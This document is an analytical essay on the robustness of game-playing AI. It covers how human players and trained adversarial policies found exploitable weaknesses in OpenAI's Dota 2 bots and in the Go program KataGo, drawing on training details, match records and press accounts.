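where $\rho_i$ is the hero's own reward, $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average and $\tau$ is team spirit. OpenAI raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so each hero first learned which of its own actions paid off and later played entirely for the team.

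OpenAI Five started from random play and learned only from self-play, whereas AlphaStar's agents began with a wide range of human strategies. A plan that any experienced player would recognise might therefore never have come up in OpenAI Five's training.

### Choosing past opponents

OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions to prevent what Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against anything but its latest predecessor. Every ten iterations (an iteration was 32 updates of the network), the system added the current version to the pool of past opponents. Each past version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the system chose it with probability

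$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

A new version started with the highest score in the pool. If a past version beat the current agent, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of past versions. Dividing by $p_i$ keeps a version's score from falling faster simply because the system chose it more often. On average, each game against the pool lowers a version's score by $0.01\,w_i/N$, where $w_i$ is the current agent's win rate against that version. The system gradually stops choosing versions that the agent always beats, but continues to train against those that still win.

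This method is similar to AlphaStar's PFSP, but it reacts more slowly. Suppose again that an agent wins 95% of its games against 99 past versions and 10% against one other, and that all of them start with equal scores. After 10,000 games against the pool, the difficult version would get only about 2% of the games against the pool. After 50,000, it would get about 41% of them, which is 8% of all training games. PFSP would give it about 77% of the games against the pool as soon as the system had good estimates of the win rates. The scores also change more slowly as the pool grows, and the real pool grew much larger than 100. The run had reached iteration 220,076 by April 5, 2019, which implies about 22,000 past versions if OpenAI kept them all.

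Speed was probably the smaller problem, because every opponent in the pool came from the same training run. Playing against them could expose OpenAI Five again to strategies it had once used, but no agent was trained specifically to find new ones.

### Randomised games

OpenAI created new situations for its bots mainly through random variation. *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (Peng, 2018) describes an early exercise in which a bot had to kill a human-controlled hero on a circular island without dying itself. People were good at avoiding the bot because they moved differently from its training opponents. After OpenAI began to vary the heroes' speed and sometimes stopped them from walking, the bot regularly beat people.

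In the June post that introduced OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) reported that one test player consistently beat the one-on-one bot until the developers increased the randomisation, after which he started to lose. This is one of the few cases in which a person had a repeatable advantage over a Dota bot and then faced a retrained version. OpenAI does not give the number of games or describe the player's strategy, so it is unclear whether the bot learned to counter that strategy or just became stronger.

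OpenAI Five's training kept these randomisations and added others. Each game used random teams of heroes. The system also assigned every hero to randomly chosen lanes and penalised it for leaving them before a random point in the game. OpenAI added this rule because earlier agents tended to move as a group of five and neglect the rest of the map. In a later experiment, the lane assignments made little difference.

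The developers also randomised the health of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that gives a large reward when killed. The bots had learned to leave Roshan alone because it usually killed them. They learned to attack it after its health was lowered in some games, but Peng reports that they then wasted time checking its health.

Random variation is also a poor way to find rare weaknesses. If the agent loses an unusual game, the next random game is likely to be quite different, whereas an exploiter, or a person who has noticed the agent's mistake, will deliberately recreate the situation.

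### Scripted decisions

Some of OpenAI Five's decisions followed hand-written rules. The rules set the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, and which items they kept ready for use. They also controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. In the final system's evaluation games, each hero always bought the same main items. During training, the system randomly removed some items from each hero's list and inserted others that people often buy for that hero. Berner and colleagues say this was the only part of the system that used data from human games.

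The scripts limited how OpenAI Five could respond to an unusual plan, because the policy could not choose to buy an item that was not on the list, even if it was the best answer. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in April 2019, OpenAI's developers said they had let the network learn to swap items between its active inventory and its backpack. The network did no better than the script, and they removed the change before the match against the world champions because training had become unstable.

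Scripted purchases may also explain some of OpenAI Five's odd behaviour. Players noticed that it placed several wards, items that reveal part of the map, in the same spot. The developers suspected that it did this to free inventory slots for more valuable items, since the scripts kept buying wards whether or not it needed them.

### The one-on-one bot of 2017

The 2017 bot played a form of Dota that some professional tournaments include as a side event. A player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or by destroying a tower. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced on August 11 that the bot had beaten the professional Dendi on stage at The International, the game's annual world championship. The announcement describes it as undefeated against many top professionals over the previous week. Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave a fuller record, which includes three lost games:

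| Date | Opponent | Public rating | Bot's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Blitz | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| August 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| August 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| August 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| August 10 | Sumail | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| August 10 | Sumail, against the August 9 version | 8,300 | 1–2 |
| August 11 | Dendi | 7,300 | 2–0 |

At the time, 99.99% of players had a rating below 7,500, so nearly all these opponents were exceptional. Sumail won games against the version that had won all ten of its games against Arteezy, who had a higher rating than Sumail. This does not establish a cycle in which Arteezy beats Sumail, Sumail beats the bot and the bot beats Arteezy, because the ratings come mostly from five-a-side games and OpenAI considered Sumail the world's best one-on-one player.

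Sumail had also just lost six games to the newer version, which was only slightly stronger by OpenAI's internal rating. He may have learned from those losses. But if the two versions were equally difficult for him, there was a 1 in 12 chance that both his wins would fall in the last three of the nine games.

Pajkatt's win has a clearer explanation. Unusually early in the game, he bought a magic wand, which stores charges and restores health. He then drew the bot into a fight that it predicted it would win, healed himself and killed it. The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with a wand that early, because OpenAI had limited training to a few dozen item builds that didn't include this one.

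The developers added Pajkatt's build to the training games. By Thursday, Sumail had noticed that the bot cast some spells from outside its opponent's vision, which prevents the opponent's wand from gaining a charge. The developers had not known about this rule. The bot may well have learned the trick from training against early wands, although OpenAI does not say so. OpenAI does not report a rematch with Pajkatt. The later wins over Arteezy and Sumail show that the bot had not become weaker overall, but they do not directly test the fix.

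On Wednesday of that week, the newest bot began losing a lot of health in the opening, and the developers considered going back to an earlier version. They then found that self-play had taught it to bait other copies of the bot into attacking recklessly. More self-play taught the bot to counter the bait. In the meantime, the developers combined Monday's bot for the opening with the new one for the rest of the game, finishing twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived. The baiting worked because the bot's usual opponents were other bots with the same habit, and it is unclear whether it would have fooled a person.

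### Three ways to beat the bot

OpenAI then set up the bot at an event at The International and let people try to beat it by any means. Visitors played more than 1,000 games, and the successful exploits fell into three groups.

The strangest strategy was creep pulling. As the bot's creeps appeared near its base, the player got them to chase him instead of marching down the lane. He repeated this until dozens were following him around the map. With those creeps out of the lane, the bot's tower eventually fell to steady damage, and the player won without having to fight the bot well.

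Other players bought an orb of venom and a wind lace at the start of the game. These made them much faster than the bot while both heroes were at level one, which allowed an early kill. They then had to use that lead to kill the bot once more.

The last group relied on razes, damaging spells that a player aims by positioning and turning the hero. Several players with ratings between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at level one by landing three to five razes in quick succession. OpenAI describes only this method as requiring a lot of skill. These players were in the top 1%, but well below Arteezy or Sumail.

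The visitors' wins are the best candidates for upsets among the Dota results of 2017 and 2018. Creep pulling in particular replaced the contest the bot was good at with one it played badly. Randomising a hero's speed or health would rarely produce such a game, because the unusual part is what the opponent does over several minutes. Another plan, rushing at the bot with couriers to distract it, did not work. OpenAI does not report how many of the 1,000 games the visitors won, how strong the creep pullers were, or how often each method failed.

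These exploits were also more valuable under one-on-one rules, where two kills win the game and one trick at level one can get a player halfway there. A single early death matters much less in a 45-minute team game.

OpenAI thought it could fix all three weaknesses in the same way as the one Pajkatt had exploited, by adding the relevant situations to training, but it did not report doing so. It also recognised that patching individual tricks would not be enough for the five-a-side game, where a system would have to cope with strange situations nobody had prepared it for.

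### OpenAI Five's defeats in August 2018

OpenAI Five played eight games against strong human teams in August 2018 and won three. Berner and colleagues list the results:

| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's result | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 | Commentators and former professionals | Win | 21:38 |
| August 5 | Commentators and former professionals | Win | 24:56 |
| August 5 | Commentators and former professionals | Loss | 35:47 |
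| August 9 | Team Secret | Win | 17:00 |
| August 9 | Team Secret | Loss | 48:46 |
| August 9 | Team Secret | Loss | 38:55 |
| August 22 | paiN Gaming | Loss | 52:29 |
| August 23 | Chinese professionals | Loss | 45:44 |

The first loss came in the third game of the August 5 match, when the audience chose OpenAI Five's heroes and deliberately picked a bad combination (OpenAI, 2018). Before the game began, the system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, according to Peng. It had learned to make such estimates from self-play, so the low figure implied that it would probably lose even to a copy of itself with the better heroes. The human team's win is therefore weak evidence that the players had found a flaw in OpenAI Five's play.

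The opponents at The International were much stronger. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes paiN Gaming as one of the world's top 18 teams. Three of the five Chinese players had played together on a competitive team, and the five had won an average of about $1 million each in tournaments. OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Peng reports that OpenAI Five had more kills than its opponents and won most of the team fights, but placed wards badly and bought unsuitable items.

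OpenAI had also changed the courier rule shortly before the tournament. Earlier versions had played with five couriers that nobody could kill, one for each hero. These brought a steady supply of healing items, which let the heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. Six days before the second loss, OpenAI began training with the usual single courier, which opponents can kill. Peng writes that the change made the bots play worse, but OpenAI did not believe it caused the losses.

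Neither defeat was an upset, because there was little reason to think that OpenAI Five was the stronger side. It had already lost two of three games to Team Secret, and Berner and colleagues say they suspected before the tournament that it was not yet as good as the best humans. Professional teams' records against other professionals are also independent evidence of their strength. A stronger team can win by playing better, without using an exploit. The losses could still reveal real weaknesses, but a weakness that only a top team can exploit is not evidence that weaker players can beat the system. A single game against each opponent is also weak evidence of reliability.

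OpenAI Five's three wins in the table each took less than 25 minutes, and its five losses each took more than 35. This fits the researchers' description of the early system, which looked for large fights and could win quickly but struggled to recover once it fell behind. The difference in length is partly because the human teams surrendered in all three of their defeats, while OpenAI Five never surrendered. The early system's weakness seems to have faded with training. In October, OpenAI Five beat another professional team, Team Lithium, in two games that each lasted more than 48 minutes. By February 2019, it had won seven more private games against professional teams.

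### Newer versions against older ones

OpenAI Five's improvement against people was matched by its results against its own earlier version. In its post about beating the world champions, OpenAI (2019) reports that the 2019 version won 99.9% of games against the version that had lost at The International. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 1,200 Elo points. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to eight times as much training computation. The newer version had trained on about 45,000 years of play, compared with about 10,000 for the older one.

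OpenAI warns that the comparison favours the newer version. Both versions had to play on the 2019 release of Dota 2, but the older one had trained on an earlier release. Patches change items, heroes and the map, so the game was somewhat unfamiliar to it. OpenAI had no other way to compare agents from different releases and does not estimate the size of the bias. Patches alone are unlikely to explain a 99.9% win rate, especially as the newer version also beat professional teams that the older one might have lost to.

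The two versions were also not independent opponents, because OpenAI Five trained partly by learning to beat its predecessors. OpenAI's TrueSkill ratings have a similar limitation, because most of the 83 reference agents came from the same training run. As with AlphaStar's main agents, a consistent ranking among these reference agents mainly shows that training did not cycle through strategies that beat one another in turn.

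Rerun, an agent that OpenAI later trained from scratch, is a better test of whether strength carries over to an unfamiliar opponent. It trained only against versions of itself, yet it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, an Elo gap of roughly 680 points. Patches probably had a smaller effect here, although Rerun had trained on the final release from the start and OpenAI Five only for its last 17 days. The result suggests that strength mattered far more than any difference in style between the two.

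Rerun's 98% win rate against the final OpenAI Five does not rule out that human players could have exploited both agents with a strategy neither had tried. Rerun had the same network design, rewards and scripts as the final OpenAI Five, so it may have had many of the same weaknesses, and Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and human teams. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot, and wrote in April 2019 that it did not know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five.

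## The human teams that beat OpenAI Five in the 2019 Arena

Team OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, lost both of their games against OpenAI Five on April 13, 2019, each in less than 40 minutes, according to ONE Esports. The writer gwern, who followed the match on Reddit, thought the first game looked even until about halfway through, when OG started to crumble. OG lost the second much faster, with towers falling within about ten minutes. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that in one game OpenAI Five began destroying barracks, important buildings inside the enemy base, after just 17 minutes.

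Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) examines how OpenAI Five won. Human players mostly stay in one lane early on, but OpenAI Five started moving heroes between lanes as soon as one of them reached level three, so that three heroes could surprise two. It also spread gold and experience more evenly. A human team usually lets one or two supporting heroes fall behind to strengthen its main heroes, whereas OpenAI Five had five heroes ready to fight. From about level nine, heroes that died often paid gold to return immediately. Dotabuff still attributes the win mostly to correct split-second decisions in fights.

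OG tried to exploit a suspected weakness by picking Riki, a hero who can become invisible and ambush lone enemies. One Dotabuff reader suggested that this failed because OpenAI Five's heroes were never alone for more than a few seconds.

Two games are a small sample, since a team with a 40% chance of winning each would lose both 36% of the time. OG also had little experience with the reduced 17-hero game. One participant in gwern's discussion pointed out that professional teams had no reason to practise it when tournaments paid prize money for the full game. OG may not have been the best team available either. The machine learning blogger Alex Irpan noted that one ranking site had them 11th in the world at the time, though he did not think a higher-ranked team would have changed the result.

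Johan Sundstein (N0tail), one of OG's players, believed the team would do better against OpenAI Five with practice. In an interview that Irpan quotes, he said OG would certainly win at least one game out of five, and would be winning "very very reliably" by fifty games. He later said the bots had exploitable flaws in how they handled vision, meaning what each team can see of the map.

Instead of playing those fifty games against OG, OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to everyone for a long weekend, in an event it called the Arena. It wanted to know to what extent people could exploit the system or otherwise beat it reliably, which could not be determined from two games against one team.

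### Four days of public games

The Arena ran for 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday, April 18, until midnight on Sunday, April 21. Players logged in with an account on Steam, the platform that distributes Dota 2, and requested a server. They could play against OpenAI Five in teams of five or play alongside some of its heroes in a separate cooperative mode. A public leaderboard showed the results. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net, these players knew they were playing OpenAI Five, could play it repeatedly, and could share what they learned.

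Many players tried to break OpenAI Five. According to ONE Esports, players discussed the bots' weaknesses in Reddit threads and on Discord servers set up for the purpose. Irpan had predicted before the event that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy, gamers' slang for an unorthodox plan that wins if the opponent doesn't know how to counter it. He thought the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. Gwern suggested that the system was very good if the whole Dota community, working together, could neither trick it nor drag it into long games.

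Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them (99.4%), and 29 teams won the other 42.

OpenAI Five's wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. People often quit when they were losing, and some quit right after hero selection if they disliked the match-up. OpenAI Five never quit, so the researchers counted all abandoned games as its wins, though they noted that a few probably ended for technical or personal reasons. Excluding abandoned games, OpenAI Five lost 42 of 4,117, or 1.0%. If nobody had been able to quit, the loss rate would probably have been between this figure and the lower rate that includes abandoned games, because people mostly abandoned games that were going badly.

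Some press reports mixed up the two ways of counting. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins, which excludes abandoned games, and a win rate of 99.4%, which includes them. Without abandoned games, the win rate is 99.0%.

Neither percentage measures how much better OpenAI Five was than a strong human team, which might also have won nearly every game against this field. Most of the teams were not regular opponents, as they averaged only 2.3 games each. In a Reddit question-and-answer session during the event, OpenAI's developers said they had no data on the teams' ratings beyond what was public.

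The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and reports that the game lasted 45 minutes and ended with a kill score of 34–24. It also mentions allegations of cheating on the human side, without explaining them. The order of the score suggests that the 34 kills were Alpha Red's. If so, the team won at least partly by outfighting OpenAI Five, which few opponents managed to do.

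Human wins became more common later. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* counts three in the first 1,000 games, which leaves 39 in the other 6,257, about twice the rate. This is weak evidence that players were learning, because with a constant chance of winning, three or fewer wins in the first 1,000 games would still happen about one time in six.

### One team with ten wins

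The wins were very unevenly distributed. Several press reports credit a single team with ten of the 42 wins. The other 28 winning teams therefore shared 32, so at least 24 of them beat OpenAI Five exactly once.

The reports disagree about the other repeat winners. GamesBeat writes that four teams won two games in a row and three teams won three, and adds in brackets that one team won ten. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) has three other teams winning three in a row. WIN.gg mentions two teams with streaks of between three and ten games. Since each of the 29 teams won at least once, one can work out the smallest total that each version allows:

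| Version | Repeat winners | Fewest wins for 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| GamesBeat, if the groups are separate | Four teams with two wins, three with three, one with ten | 48 |
| GamesBeat, if each group includes the next | Four teams with at least two wins, of which three had at least three and one had ten | 43 |
| Engadget | One team with ten wins, three others with three | 44 |
| WIN.gg | One team with a streak of ten, one with a streak of three | 40 |

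Only WIN.gg's version fits the official total of 42 games lost by OpenAI Five, but the same article mistakenly gives 42 as the number of teams that beat it.

The mismatch may come from how people formed teams. GamesBeat reports that 115 players beat the bots in competitive mode, but 29 full teams of five with no shared members would include 145. Unless some teams were short of players, some people must have won with more than one team. A group that changed one member between wins might count as one team in one tally and two in another. Such overlap could also mean that fewer than 29 independent groups worked out how to win.

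GamesBeat reports a 24% win rate for teams with at least one win. If this is 42 wins divided by all the games those teams played, they played about 175 games, or six each, and the other 3,164 teams lost all of the remaining 7,080 or so.

The 24% figure overstates a typical winning team's chance in each game because it includes only teams that won at least once. Suppose 100 teams each play six games, with a 1% chance of winning each one. About six teams will win a game, and those six will have a win rate of about 17%, although they are no better than the rest. The 24 or more teams with a single win could have been lucky in the same way.

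Luck of this kind does not explain the ten-win team's record. ESTNN's *Open AI has a 99%+ Win-Rate Over Human Players* reports, citing the leaderboard, that the team won ten times in a row, and ONE Esports and WIN.gg also describe a ten-game streak. Even a team with a 24% chance of winning each game would win ten straight only about 6 times in 10 million. The probability of such a streak starting anywhere in the 175 games is still only about 1 in 10,000.

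A team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win all of its next ten games only about once in a thousand attempts. Many teams that good would have won far more than 32 games between them. The team was therefore probably a clear favourite against OpenAI Five by the time its streak began.

This conclusion depends on the wins having been consecutive. Neither the press reports nor Berner and colleagues' account of the event names the team, gives its total number of games or lists its results in order. Without the streak, the published figures are consistent with win rates from 7% to 100%. The other 28 teams must have played at least 32 games to win 32, so the ten-win team could have played anywhere from ten to 143 of the 175 games. A high win rate is much more likely because three outlets report a streak, one of them citing the leaderboard, but Engadget says only that the team won ten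 games.

During the event, OpenAI's developers said they planned to publish an analysis of the results along with the replay files. The replays would show who the team was, whether it lost several games before finding its method, and whether any later opponent copied that method.

### Winning without fighting

ONE Esports gives the best account of the team's method, a consistent plan to avoid the part of the game OpenAI Five played best. OpenAI Five had a large advantage in fights between two full teams. It focused all five heroes' attacks on the same target and was very good at judging how much damage each hero could survive. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, somewhat faster than the roughly 250 milliseconds typical of people reacting to something they see. One developer thought this mattered less than the bots never being surprised. When a person and a bot raced for something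 both expected, the person almost always won.

The team used split pushing, which means attacking where the enemy is not. A group of five heroes can be in only one of the three lanes at a time. If the group comes to defend a tower, the attackers leave and pressure another lane. If it ignores them, it loses the tower. Done well, this forces the stronger side to keep choosing between attacking and defending, and prevents the big fight that would favor it.

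The obvious counter to the raids is to ignore them and attack the human base. To prevent this, the team cut creeps, killing OpenAI Five's computer-controlled soldiers before they got near the base. Dota's backdoor protection makes buildings much harder to destroy when the attackers have no creeps with them, so OpenAI Five's heroes could reach the base but could not break through its buildings.

Invisibility made the raids safer. The players used it to escape when several of OpenAI Five's heroes tried to trap one of them, and to approach buildings, attack them and run away. OG had also tried to use invisibility, but mainly with a hero who is best at killing isolated enemies, and OpenAI Five's heroes were rarely alone. Buildings can't move together for protection, so OpenAI Five's weakness against invisibility helped a team that attacked buildings much more.

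In the final step, the players rushed the ancient. They bought items that increased their damage to buildings and attacked the ancient once it was exposed, and OpenAI Five did not react quickly enough to defend it. A team could therefore win without ever being ahead in fights, as long as it destroyed the ancient before the bots returned.

These steps support one another, which may explain why the method was hard to find and copy. Split pushing alone would leave the human base open to an attack by all five enemy heroes. Cutting creeps protects the base but does not win the game, and it takes heroes deep into enemy territory, where they can easily die. The players also had to resist joining fights, which is difficult when a teammate is in trouble. The visitors who beat the 2017 bot by leading its creeps around the map also used creeps to avoid a fair contest, but the Arena teams needed five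 people to do it together for most of a game.

Self-play had probably given OpenAI Five little practice against such a team, because its training opponents fought in a group just as often as it did. One of OpenAI's developers said that OpenAI Five did much more than constantly push with five heroes, but that this push was especially dangerous because it coordinated its heroes so well. He added that self-play had led it to underestimate how well the push would work against people, who defended less well than it did.

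Before the Arena, some Dota players thought the limited choice of heroes protected OpenAI Five from split pushing. A participant in gwern's discussion argued that the mobile heroes best suited to it were not among the 17 available, and a Dotabuff reader made a similar point about heroes that can hold off large waves of creeps alone. If they were right, the ten-win team succeeded without the best heroes for split pushing, and the same policy might have been easier to beat in the full game. But OpenAI Five would also have trained on the extra heroes, so the comparison is uncertain.

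ONE Esports does not break down the strategy game by game or show which parts were necessary. ESTNN provides some independent support. Its writer watched several games and also noticed that OpenAI Five had trouble with invisible heroes. He thought the team was more likely to have found and exploited a bug than to be simply that good.

### Scripts, missing information and bad habits

A weakness matters less if more training could remove it. In a tweet that ONE Esports quotes, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, called the scripted parts of the system a "clear weakness" that training would not change. He said OpenAI Five could still learn other aspects of the game, such as invisibility.

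OpenAI Five's trouble with invisible heroes probably came from both its scripts and its learned policy. Players deal with invisible heroes by placing wards that detect them or using a dust that reveals them. Scripts bought OpenAI Five's wards, while the policy decided where to place them and how to move when an invisible enemy might be nearby. Training could improve those decisions, but if the script bought too few means of detection, the policy could not correct that. The policy also used wards poorly. One developer listed warding among the things that had been unexpectedly hard to learn, and thought OpenAI Five had done it better in the previous summer's match against commentators and former professionals.

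Because OpenAI Five bought items from fixed lists, it also could not respond to a planned rush on the ancient as a human might, by buying an item to return to base faster or to clear creeps at a distance. The developers had tried letting it learn what to buy, with promising results, but ran out of time before the OG match and the Arena.

Some of OpenAI Five's mistakes came from missing information. It received data about the game through a programming interface rather than from the screen. One Reddit user pointed out that the bots could not see the area covered by Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone inside it, so they walked in, took damage and walked out. A developer confirmed that OpenAI had left out some of the available observations. The team had once taken a long time to realise that the bots were not attacking a certain homing missile because nobody had given them the means to see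 and target it. More self-play with the same inputs would at best teach the bots to react to the damage faster.

The most damaging failures in ONE Esports' account, however, came from flaws in the learned policy, not from scripts or missing data. OpenAI Five could not respond to split pushing, and its heroes did not go home in time to defend the ancient, even though it could see its own buildings and no script stopped them from returning. More training could in principle have fixed both flaws, but only if they had led to losses in training games. In self-play, that requires a copy of the policy to discover a plan that exploits them and carry it out well enough to win.

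The developers were cautious about such explanations. One said that in a project this complex, it was often hard to tell whether a skill was difficult for the system to learn or somebody had made a programming mistake.

### Were the winners weaker overall?

The 115 winning players had an average rating of 6,500, and GamesBeat reports that 63% of them held Immortal, the game's highest rank. They were very strong by ordinary standards, since a rating of 5,000 was at about the 95th percentile according to OpenAI's April post. But five of the six well-known players who had faced the one-on-one bot in 2017 were rated above 7,000, and a team of average Arena winners would probably have lost most of its games against OG in normal Dota.

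This suggests a cycle in which OpenAI Five beats OG, OG beats the Arena winners, and the Arena winners beat OpenAI Five. If so, the winners would be weaker than OpenAI Five against professional teams, as an upset requires. But each link has problems.

OG's two losses are the only public evidence for the first link, and OG had not practised against the bots. OpenAI also announced three private series against other professional teams, each of which OpenAI Five won 2–0. Its eight straight wins, including the two over OG, make it unlikely that such teams had more than about a 30% chance of winning a game when they first met OpenAI Five. The wins are much weaker evidence of what the same teams could do after studying the bots. An average winning team in the Arena played about six games, and the ten-win team played at least ten, so part of their advantage over OG may have been experience against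 OpenAI Five.

The second link is a guess based on ratings, because no games between OG and the winning teams have been reported. The ratings also measure how well individuals play the full game, not how well five people play together in a reduced version.

The third link is well supported for some team, but may not hold for a team of average winners. Alpha Red was a professional team, and other professionals may have taken part without announcing it. Irpan expected professionals to try, because a team that consistently beat OpenAI Five would get a lot of free publicity, while one that failed could keep quiet. The average rating of all the winners is weak evidence about the ten-win team, which made up at most five of the 115 players. If its members had been rated 8,000 instead of 6,500, the overall average would have risen by only 65 points.

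The ten-win team may therefore have been strong amateurs with a clever plan, or professionals who would have matched OpenAI Five after a few practice games anyway. The team avoided fights, which makes the first explanation plausible, since players who expect to lose fights naturally avoid them. But professionals would have expected to lose those fights too, so avoiding them would also have been sensible for a professional team.

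### A frozen opponent

David Farhi, one of the developers, said on Reddit that OpenAI Five was not learning from its Arena games. The team had exported a frozen version of the policy a few days before the event, while self-play training continued separately. He said the team probably wouldn't switch to a newer version, because the improvement would be too small to justify the technical risk. WIN.gg reports that everyone faced the same version, and that human teams took advantage of this by repeating whatever had worked.

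OpenAI Five's policy was frozen, but its play still varied because it chose each action at random, using probabilities its network calculated, and the heroes changed from game to game. A team therefore could not win by memorising one sequence of moves. If the ten wins were consecutive, the plan must have worked across a range of heroes and situations, but always against a policy with the same tendencies.

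Adding the Arena games to OpenAI Five's training would probably have made no difference. Farhi said the whole event had so far produced less play than one training iteration, which took about a minute. He said human games would be vastly outnumbered by millions of games between bots. By the end, according to GamesBeat, people had spent 10.7 years playing with or against OpenAI Five, which was about as much data as self-play generated in 12 minutes. To fix the weakness, OpenAI would have had to make the ten-win team's strategy far more common in training, for example by having OpenAI Five often play an opponent built to use it.

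OpenAI did not report trying this. It had already decided to retire OpenAI Five from competition, and the training run ended the day after the Arena closed. It is therefore unknown whether the winning strategy would have kept working if OpenAI had responded to it, or whether OpenAI Five could have learned to defend against it without getting worse at the early attacks that beat OG.

### Brockman's reading of the result

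Brockman called the Arena a massive experiment to see whether people could exploit OpenAI Five with "the entire Internet trying to break it." He told GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that works against hand-programmed game bots. He said this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future systems robust and hard to subvert.

The evidence supports the narrow claim about easy exploits. A trick anyone could use would have spread quickly among thousands of players sharing ideas, as tricks against the one-on-one bot did in 2017, but at least 24 of the 29 winning teams never won again. Without the ten-win team, humans won only 32 of more than 7,100 games, or about 0.4%. The method ONE Esports describes also required far more planning and teamwork than buying two particular items at the start of the game.

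But OpenAI had originally asked whether anyone could beat OpenAI Five reliably, and an exploit can be reliable even if it is hard to carry out. The ten-win team matters more here than the 3,164 teams that never won, because exploitability depends on the best opponent rather than the average one. Ten straight wins are consistent with a true win rate between about 69% and 100%. Even the lower figure would put OpenAI Five's exploitability at about 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 0.5. This estimate is somewhat generous to the team, because its streak was singled out as the best of thousands of records.

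The wider claim about robustness is therefore harder to accept. The Arena showed that a reliable way to beat OpenAI Five was difficult to find in 78 hours, but it did not show that winning would stay difficult once somebody had found one. The ten-win team's approach reached the press within days. If other players could have learned it from replays, OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate would have fallen as the same version stayed online, but OpenAI closed the Arena before anyone could test this.

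## A Go adversary that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Nobody has reported how the Arena's ten-win team did against other strong teams, so it may not have been weaker than OpenAI Five. In Go, researchers did test the winner's overall strength. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which normally plays far better than any human. The same program lost to Tony Wang, one of its creators and a novice at Go, according to *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website.

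The researchers call such a program an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to make a particular opponent play badly. Adam Gleave had earlier trained adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. As Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up to the Go study, those robots performed below human level, so they may have been vulnerable simply because they weren't very good. Attacking KataGo tested whether a much stronger system would be less vulnerable.

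### KataGo and its search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learns by self-play and uses one network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. KataGo can also use the network to search through possible continuations before each move. This search is measured in visits, each of which is roughly one position examined.

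Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human. At 512 visits, they estimate it is more than 600 Elo points above the top human. They linked KataGo to human players through a chain of results between programs, which assumes that Elo ratings carry over from one opponent to the next. Their adversary shows that this assumption can fail badly, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the chain starts from a program that won all 20 games against four top-30 professionals, and the estimated margin is large.

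### Training against a frozen KataGo

The adversary trained much like an AlphaStar exploiter. It played a frozen snapshot of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, a method the researchers call victim-play. Its network started from random parameters and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network it attacked. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but not inspect its parameters.

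A random player would lose every game against KataGo, so the adversary practised on easier opponents first, as AlphaStar's main exploiters did. It began with an early snapshot of KataGo that played without search, and moved on to a later snapshot once it won more than half its games. After it reached the newest one, the researchers gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. KataGo's training method has the network predict details such as who will own each point on the board, so the adversary could learn something even from games it lost, which gave it an advantage over the chess attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained.

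### The pass attack and the objection about scoring

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo then passed without capturing those stones, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The rules used for computer Go gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, so the adversary won with its corner. In a sample of these games, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points after its last move, but KataGo lost by 86 one move later.

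As in the Go attack by Timbers and colleagues, human players would have removed the dead stones and given the victim the game. Some observers suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned to play under human conventions, and that the adversary had exploited a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained on essentially these rules and received them as an input, and that they had switched off its optional settings for human-style play. The early pass was therefore a real mistake under the rules of the match. But it is not much of a weakness in Go, and KataGo stopped passing early with as few as 32 visits of search.

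The researchers' second attack does not depend on a scoring convention. They changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass until passing was safe, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They trained a new adversary against this protected version, and it learned to win by capturing many stones. These wins do not depend on the code change either, because the new adversary did slightly better against the original KataGo than against the protected one.

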